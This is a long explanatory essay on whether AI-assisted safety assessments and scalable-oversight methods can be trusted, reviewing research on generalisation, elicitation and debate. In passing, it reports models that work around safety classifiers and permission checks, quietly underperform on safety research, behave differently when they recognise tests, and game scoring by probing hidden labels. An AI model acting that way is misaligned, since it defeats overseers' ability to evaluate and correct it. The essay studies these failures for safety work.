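5. Developers can't count on experience to correct a mistaken assessment, because the mistake may lead them to deploy a system that does irreversible harm.

If all of this is true, a developer could run a large research programme in which no agent cheats and still release a dangerous system, confident that it is safe.

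Safety assessments depend on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". No single test measures that risk, so people have to weigh many kinds of evidence and decide which word fits, with no known correct answer to check their decision against.

Agents are also weaker at this kind of judgement than at work a program can check. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, though, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. By November 2026, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic nevertheless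 found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when biologists worked with Mythos 5.2. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. Reviewers noticed these failures, so they are evidence that agents judge badly, but not that people will miss the bad judgement.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons for it. Training AI on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. And future research may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

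These reasons are not equally well supported. Wen and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to see, at least for reviewers in a hurry. The idea that safety research will come to depend on incomprehensible arguments is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many errors in current models' research are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

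Whether experience can correct a bad assessment depends on how much harm the first mistake does. Physicists believed in the aether for decades without endangering anyone, and gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. AI developers still have some opportunity to learn in this way. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It could make this correction because the incidents were survivable. Developers have much less opportunity to learn from mistakes with a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, and they may not know in advance which system that is.

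Agents also may not always do their best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. Whether or not it is deliberate, undisclosed weak work adds to the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect from agents that are trying to help.

### Five checks with the same blind spot

Even if every study is sound, researchers can combine the results badly. Suppose a developer runs five checks on a new model, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all five miss the flaw in one case in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they all miss exactly the same flaws, perhaps because they rest on the same false assumption, all five miss it in one case in ten.

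A small overlap in what the checks miss is enough to greatly increase the share of dangerous flaws that get past all of them. Suppose 1% of these flaws fall into a blind spot that all five checks share, and each check independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each check's overall miss rate is still 10%, but about 1% of the flaws now get past all five, compared with 0.001% if the checks were fully independent.

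| What the checks share | Chance that all five miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after five clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| A blind spot covering 1% of flaws | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| All their misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 |

The last column assumes that the developer initially saw a 20% chance that the model had such a flaw, and that the checks never raise false alarms. With the 1% blind spot, a developer who treats the checks as independent underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of about 1,000. Running 50 more checks of the same kind would not help, because they would all miss the same 1%.

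The overlap is also hard to detect. If the developer planted 100 known flaws to test the checks, any two checks would both miss about 1.8 flaws on average, compared with 1.0 if they were independent. A trial of that size is too small to detect the difference. Comparing checks in pairs can also miss the overlap completely. Suppose checks A and B each miss a random half of all flaws, and check C misses a flaw whenever A and B give the same result. Any two of the checks both miss a flaw 25% of the time, as independent checks would. But all three miss a flaw 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for independent checks.

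Models' ability to recognise tests could make every behavioural test err in the same direction. Anthropic looked for such effects in its audits of Mythos 5.2 by measuring the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

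In a rough estimate from one task, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised every test in a safety assessment as a test, the results could all be wrong in the same way.

The practical answer is to use checks that fail for different reasons. Monitoring real use, for example, does not depend on the model mistaking a test for reality. At Anthropic, it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But monitoring can miss well-hidden behaviour, and it finds problems only after they have occurred.

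Bowkis and colleagues also point to methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These help with dependencies that somebody has thought of, such as two papers that use the same technique. Basing the assessment on a few key studies would simplify the map, but if an agent picks those studies, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

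### What reviewers can still judge

Many safety-critical behaviours are not hard to judge. If reviewers have a record of what an agent did, they can usually tell whether it deleted files against instructions, pretended to have run a test or hid a mistake from its user. Developers can train directly on these labels, and the fall in false claims of task completion suggests that models can improve considerably on such behaviours. This is a strong reason to doubt that hard tasks make all safety training unreliable.

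Human supervision is less effective at catching deception when a reviewer has to understand difficult work to recognise it. For example, reviewers couldn't tell whether Fable 5.2's summaries were false without comparing them with its code. Training on labels for honesty in ordinary situations protects people in extraordinary ones only if the honest behaviour carries over, which depends on easy-to-hard generalisation.

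Another reply is that checking is often easier than doing. This is clearly true of computer-checked proofs and often true of code, but an easier check can still be unreliable. Wen and colleagues' student reviewers could run the programs they judged and did not have to write them, yet they erred 45.7% of the time after training. The full set of tests would have caught those errors, but someone had to write it first. There may be no equivalent set of tests for a conclusion about how a future model will behave.

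The most encouraging evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about how language models' personas are structured and can be controlled, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

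The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering and proposed hypotheses close to the researchers' own, but they abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The paper's reviewer called this "a huge leap". A second run of one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

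Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. The papers therefore contained the kind of poor inference without deceit that Bowkis and colleagues fear, except that the experts noticed it.

This is good evidence that experts can recognise bad agent research in very favourable conditions. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, took far longer than usual over the review, and knew that an AI had written the paper. They may also have preferred their own approach. Both papers were plainly poor, so the study doesn't test whether the same experts would notice one serious error in an otherwise excellent paper. Two papers would also be too few to measure how often experts notice such errors.

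Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of about 0.33, no better than in the worked example of two annotators looking for unsafe outputs. Safety assessments that draw on hundreds of AI-written studies would have to rely on review closer to this than to months of specialist attention.

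AI reviewers might fill the gap. The agents had to submit their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, although it listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so testing whether this one can tell good research from bad would require giving it good papers as well.

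In practice, such reviews might do little to improve the underlying research. When criticised, the agents usually added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than rethinking the research. In their final reports, they also cited the fact that one lenient outside review tool had accepted early drafts. If developers trained agents on AI reviewers' verdicts, the same mechanism would apply, and the remaining errors would be the ones those reviewers miss.

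Questioning an agent about its work may not reveal whether the work is correct either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may have learned that people mostly challenge wrong answers. It may then abandon a correct answer when challenged, so a reviewer who asks "are you sure?" learns little if the model changes its answer. The researchers inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour because they could not examine the models' internal workings.

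Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding test of reviewers. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the test would measure how many get through and which kinds of review catch them. Planted errors may still be easier to find than those that training produces, as Wen and colleagues' failed detector suggests, so a good result would be an upper limit on how well reviewers do.

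## Can training on easy tasks replace labels for hard ones?

If the honesty a model learns on ordinary tasks carries over to work that reviewers can't follow, developers may not need reliable labels for that work. They could train the model only on easier tasks that people judge well and rely on it to do well on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. This works surprisingly well on exam questions. But researchers have mostly tested it on hard tasks whose answers people already know, and developers need it most on tasks that people get wrong.

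### Bringing out what a model already knows

A model's pretraining data includes textbooks, but also forum arguments, pupils' mistakes and trick questions. Given a physics problem, the model may continue in the style of any of these. A few labelled examples can steer it towards giving the correct answer. Researchers call this elicitation, because the labels bring out knowledge the model already has. Ten primary-school science questions may therefore be enough to make a model use the college chemistry it learned in pretraining, though they couldn't teach it that chemistry.

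Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They measured how well a model answered hard questions after seeing no labelled examples, easy ones or hard ones, and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (score with easy labels − score with none) / (score with hard labels − score with none)

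Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no labels, 60% after training on hard labels and 58% after training on easy ones. The easy labels recover 8 of the 10 points gained from hard labels, or 80%. In most of the experiments, easy labels recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain, even with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. The examples did more than show the model the answer format, because trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results.

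Transfer weakened as the training questions became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even 57% is a lot for questions written for eight-year-olds, though the team couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the test questions during pretraining.

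### When hard labels cost more and contain more errors

Easy labels can be the better purchase even if each one is less useful than a hard label. Hase and colleagues first assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so the money for 20 hard labels would buy 40 easy ones. For the same money, training on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often. On their college questions, easy labels did better once 10% of them were wrong, against 20% of the hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested cost and noise separately, but a developer would usually face both. With $1,000 to spend and made-up prices, the choice might look like this:

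| | Easy labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each | $5 | $10 |
| Number bought | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong | 20 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Correct | 180 | 80 |

Both purchases contain 20 wrong labels, but the set of easy labels contains more than twice as many correct ones. Hard labels would still be better if training on easy labels transferred poorly to hard tasks.

It is quite plausible that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. The estimated error rate for Humanity's Last Exam was somewhat more than twice MMLU's, though both were lower than the error rates at which training on easy labels gave better results. The experiment also controlled only how often the labels were wrong, not the direction of the errors. Systematic errors in the hard labels would strengthen the case for using easy labels that people get right.

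### Training an evaluator instead

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that evaluates solutions might transfer to hard problems better than one that writes them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on step-by-step labels for solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then had it score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5.

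The evaluator was most useful for choosing among many attempts. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems when the evaluator weighted the votes of 1,024 solutions per problem. Without labels for hard problems, a plain majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The evaluator's advantage was larger on the harder levels. In programming, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of fully solved interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7%.

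The team also used the evaluator as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and this produced its best-known result. A smaller model trained with labels only from levels 1 to 3 scored 34.0% on the whole test, against 33.0% for the best earlier model trained with labels from every level. Most of the improvement, however, came on easy problems:

| | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
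|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 |
| After | 128 | 42 |

Solving three more hard problems could easily be chance. The team also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it on problems from all five levels, so known answers to hard problems played a small part. The results from having the evaluator choose among many attempts are better evidence that its judgement carried over to hard problems.

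### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI tried a different substitute for good labels, with a small model standing in for the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model could have copied the mistakes, but if it could already do the task, the labels might only need to indicate which task it was.

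The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of 0% means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

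On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The team then added a training term that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

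PGR was about 10%, and almost never above 20%, when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how developers use human judgement. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for models that surpass people.

PGR can also overstate how much weak labels help. Suppose the strong model in the example would have scored 72% with no labels. The weak labels then added only 3 of the 18 points that correct labels would have added, or 17%, although the PGR is 50%. Hase and colleagues therefore measured progress from the strong model's score without labels. PGR is still useful for testing whether a model can surpass its supervisor.

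### Difficult for people or difficult for models?

The most serious challenge to the early results comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Earlier studies mostly sorted questions by human measures such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Their "students" were language models, with between 4,354 and 5,870 of them for each of six datasets. In the version they used, called the Rasch model,

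probability that model j answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The same formula turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices, using two scores in place of ability and difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

The team sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighbouring groups, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the range. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, models sometimes did worse than before training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones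 either.

The questions that models found hard were often not the ones that looked hard by human measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the questions in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated:

| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | MATH (competition problems) | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
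| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

This helps explain why the studies disagree. A set of questions that are easy for people can include many that are hard for models, such as counting tasks. A model trained on that set has already been trained on some hard questions, so good results on college questions don't show that it can generalise from questions that are easy for models to much harder ones. Kordi and colleagues removed this overlap, and much of the transfer disappeared.

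For supervision, however, difficulty for people matters more, because labels are scarce and unreliable where people struggle, regardless of what models find difficult. Hase and colleagues deliberately defined difficulty by people's ability to label correctly. Their results are encouraging for tasks that are hard for experts but within the model's ability, but Kordi and colleagues' results are a better guide when a task is hard for both, as original research often is.

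Several features of the newer study may also make transfer look worse than it is. The hardest groups probably contain unusually many questions with wrong answer keys, because questions that models fail tend to have them, and better training wouldn't raise scores on those questions. Some groups were also small, and a score near 50% on a group of 117 science questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The models had already been through instruction training, which leaves less to elicit. Finally, easy labels could bring only a small gain and still recover 70% to 100% of the gain from hard labels, if that gain would have been small too.

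The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler planning problems improved performance on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning transferred best.

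If developers can get some labels at every difficulty level, training on a mixture seems safest. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models learned mathematics from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. They generally did worse when trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems than when trained on a varied set.

### Are flawed solutions to hard problems better than nothing?

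Developers could also train on labels for hard tasks despite expecting some to be wrong. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared this with using cleaner labels for easier parts of the same problems. The researchers took about 42,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and had a model split each into two or three subtasks. They replaced a chosen share of the solutions with wrong ones and trained a model on either the whole problems or the subtasks.

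Training on whole problems worked much better than training on subtasks. Even when 90% of the whole-problem solutions ended in a wrong answer, models trained on them scored about 11 points higher on a competition mathematics test than models trained on subtasks with 10% wrong. On several tests, they also scored higher than models trained on subtasks with no errors.

This result is plausible because a solution can reach a wrong answer through one slip and get everything else right. In a sample of GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, only 11.7% of the steps were faulty, or one or two steps in a solution of 13. Another model, Command-R, made errors in 40% of its steps. The quality of the reasoning in the training solutions mattered more than whether their final answers were correct. Training on Command-R's solutions, 88% of which ended in a wrong answer, gave a test score of 32.8%, while training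 on GPT-4o-mini's, 90% of which did, gave 44.8%.

The finding therefore applies to worked solutions, but probably not to labels that give only a verdict. If a reviewer marks outputs only as "safe" or "unsafe" and gets 90% of them wrong, the labels contain no reasoning for a model to learn from, and training on them would teach it to give the opposite of the right answer. Hase and colleagues' noise test is closer to this case, because most of their labels were choices among fixed answers.

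The comparison also put subtasks at a disadvantage. The model had already trained on easier mathematics, so the subtasks had less to add, and a subtask doesn't show how to combine the parts into a full solution. Training on both worked slightly better than training on whole problems alone. When half of the hard solutions were wrong, adding subtasks raised average accuracy on five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. The wrong solutions came from AI models, and nobody has shown that human experts' wrong solutions would be as useful.

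### Doing without labels altogether

If labels only bring out what a model knows, perhaps the model can supply them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that searches for a set of labels with a high value of

score = α × (how predictable each label is from the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. Predictability is high when the labels follow one coherent idea, such as "this solution is correct". It would also be high if every solution were labelled correct, so the method penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem.

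With no outside labels, the method matched training on correct labels for school mathematics and for questions about common misconceptions. It guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The team also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the chatbot scored about as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another production reward model gave these scores, so they show that the chatbot met Anthropic's existing standard of quality but don't establish whether that standard was right.

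The method can find only ideas that already stand out to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to infer that preference from the poems.

A more worrying failure occurs when the wrong idea stands out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods alongside a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe only on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder tasks. Their tests had three features that earlier ones usually lacked:

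- **Distractions.** The team added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When they asked whether politicians' claims were true, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead.
- **Few dangerous examples.** The task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. No label-free method ranked a safe example above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on easy statements managed 87% with a large model, but only 67% with a small one.
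- **Questions without an answer.** When the team mixed political opinions with maths problems, every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

No method did well on all three, and combining methods helped only in part. The probe's 87% is still encouraging for safety work, because people can label easy examples without having seen the rare danger. Canavan and colleagues didn't test stronger methods, such as fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which may work better. Some of the mixtures were also artificial.

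### Automated research on weak supervision

In 2026 Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how the agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The strong model had four billion parameters and its teacher had half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

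This is a large improvement on the roughly 10% that Burns and colleagues had recovered on this kind of task, but the models were far smaller and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents used this freedom in ways the team hadn't foreseen. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out a hidden label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. In programming tasks, agents ran the code, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's own judgement.

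The team checked for overfitting by testing two of the methods on new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they used the model's knowledge poorly and that a better version could still work.

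Even when the agents didn't cheat, they depended on a score that can't be calculated without correct labels. Such research can find a method on tasks with known answers, and developers might then apply it to tasks without known answers, but the research can't confirm that the method works there. In a later Anthropic project, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception and sycophancy. Those tests also need someone to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

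### Tasks on which people are wrong

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that people can label reliably with enough effort, because researchers need the right answers to check whether a model does well on hard tasks. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Pretraining text also contains a lot of correct work on such tasks. A problem that people consistently misjudge may have neither reliable labels nor much correct work in the pretraining text.

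On easy tasks, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a reviewer would believe" are almost the same instruction. Suppose reviewers are right on 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truth and reviewers' belief agree | 990 | 600 |
| They differ | 10 | 400 |

A model will do almost equally well on the easy tasks whichever instruction it has learned, but its behaviour on the hard ones will depend heavily on which it learned. If the labels come directly from reviewers, those on the ten easy tasks that could distinguish the instructions will all match the wrong one. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, but checking them against proofs or measurements would, especially for questions that people often get wrong but that someone can settle with little effort.

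Some evidence suggests that models can give the true answer even when popular belief is wrong. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method did well on common misconceptions, where many people are wrong in the same way. But people have already corrected these misconceptions, and the corrections are probably in the model's training data. The blog-post task is less informative, because annotators who are right 60% of the time are mostly guessing rather than being misled.

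In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the strong models overcame many of the small model's mistakes, which are not purely random. Human mistakes may be harder to overcome. Pretraining text is full of human beliefs, so a strong model can probably imitate a person's errors more easily than a small model's. Canavan and colleagues' methods had difficulty ignoring a character's opinion, which suggests that this is a real danger.

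Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about even some of the smaller judgements within fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks, so developers may not have suitable easy examples for these tasks.

Researchers could run a test closer to the real problem by having people label subjects outside their expertise, as Burns and colleagues suggest, and grading the trained model against specialists' answers. This would show whether the model adopts misconceptions that the novices share, but it couldn't detect mistakes that the specialists also make. To catch those, researchers would need to train a model and then test it on questions whose answers become known only later, such as the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Without such a check, as Canavan and colleagues warn, a method that has stopped working may give no sign of it until it fails catastrophically.

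## Can a hard judgement be split into parts that people can check?

If training on easy tasks doesn't carry over to hard ones, developers can try to make the hard judgement itself easier. Suppose a reviewer has one day to decide whether a 400-page safety report justifies releasing an AI agent that will manage a hospital's drug orders. The reviewer can't check 400 pages in a day, but could check whether one table matches the test logs. Researchers have proposed several methods, called scalable oversight, for building a verdict on the whole report from small checks like this, with AI doing most of the work. These methods work only if the small checks together lead to the right verdict, and for some judgements they don't.

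### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by putting easier ones to copies of an AI model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training loop that would apply to the safety report like this:

1. The reviewer starts from the question "Does this report justify release?" and asks the model easier ones, such as "Did the tests include overdoses?"
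2. Copies of the model answer, and the reviewer combines their answers into a verdict.
3. A second model learns to imitate how the reviewer chooses questions and combines answers, so the process can run many times without the reviewer.
4. The main model learns to predict the resulting verdicts in one step. The loop then starts again with a better helper.

At first the model answers at random, so the only good answers are those the reviewer could give unaided. Once the model has learned these, the reviewer can use the model's answers to answer slightly harder questions. If every question splits into ten others, three levels of splitting produce a verdict based on 1,000 small checks, though nobody handles more than ten answers at once.

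Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. But a fixed program, rather than a person, split the questions, so the experiments show that the loop can work when a correct way to split the task exists. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split real tasks.

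### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling uses trained agents to help people judge the next agent's work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). For the safety report, people would first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided, such as comparing tables with logs. That agent would help them judge whether a chapter's conclusions follow from its tables. Their judgements would train a reward model, which would train a second agent to assess chapters. With the second agent's help, people could judge whole reports and train an agent to write them.

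The method assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. But Leike and colleagues point out that judging a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to write. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives a reason not to rely on explanations too much, because training made the models' arguments more misleading.

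Mistakes can also pass from one level to the next. If the first agent overlooks missing rows in a table, people will judge the chapters, and later the whole report, from incomplete data.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the best-known early test with real human feedback. The OpenAI team cut novels into passages, had GPT-3 summarise each one, then had it summarise groups of summaries until a single summary remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries, reading only the text the model had received. The team estimated that the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

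To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the model's summaries were much worse on average than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

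A model summarizing a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* reported a proposal of marriage. In the passage, someone asks for the main character's hand, but the rest of the chapter, which the model was not given, makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. Reviewers were instructed to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so even a careful reviewer could have approved the mistake.

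Other information is lost because no single part contains enough of it. A mystery may depend on an early detail that seems unimportant until the end. Resentment between two characters may be a main theme of a book, yet build through remarks too small to include in a chapter summary. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but human reviewers still have the same problem with any record too long for them to read.

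### How errors compound

If a verdict depends on 20 independent steps and a reviewer judges each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Steps | Each judged correctly 98% of the time | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |

The harm from reviewer errors depends on how the steps combine. Suppose a reviewer misjudges each step 2% of the time and rejects the safety report if any of its 20 steps looks wrong. The reviewer will then reject a sound report 33% of the time. A report with one bad step will be approved only 1.4% of the time, because the reviewer would have to miss that step and raise no false alarm about the other 19 (0.02 × 0.98¹⁹). Compounding makes this kind of review too strict, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. When people summarise summaries,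 by contrast, an unnoticed mistake becomes part of the evidence for the next level.

An argument can also allow for some mistakes by the reviewer. If all 20 pieces of evidence are sound and the conclusion needs only 15 of them, the reviewer would have to misjudge at least six to reject it wrongly. The chance of that is about two in a million.

Adding reviewers also helps. If three reviewers judge each step and the majority decides, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from 67% to 98%, but this requires 60 judgements instead of 20. All of these figures assume that mistakes are independent.

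### Debate

Debate reduces the number of steps a person has to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

In a debate about the safety report, the critic might claim that the test of the dose alarm in chapter 7 is invalid. The defender replies that the test used six months of real orders. The critic answers that the orders for March are missing, and the judge checks the list of files. If the report rests on 1,000 small claims, the judge may have to settle only this one, because the critic has an incentive to find the weakest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from code review, where a dispute over a large change narrows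 to which version of a library the live system uses.

### Do debates help human judges?

The largest recent experiments with people found a modest benefit from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

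Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer and took questions from the judge, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started lower, so it finished only 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group. The percentages imply 92 participants in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups that small, the final gap could easily be chance.

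Participants were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could train on the confident judgements and send the others to someone with more time. Majority votes were also more accurate than single judges, at 62.5% after the debate, but discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

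*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Both results depend on what researchers compare debate with. Suppose a model knows the right answer 90% of the time. In a typical consultancy test, researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge who always accepts its answer is correct 50% of the time. If the model can instead argue for the answer it believes, the same judge is correct 90% of the time. A debate that raises the judge's accuracy to 75% therefore does better than the first kind of consultancy but worse than the second.

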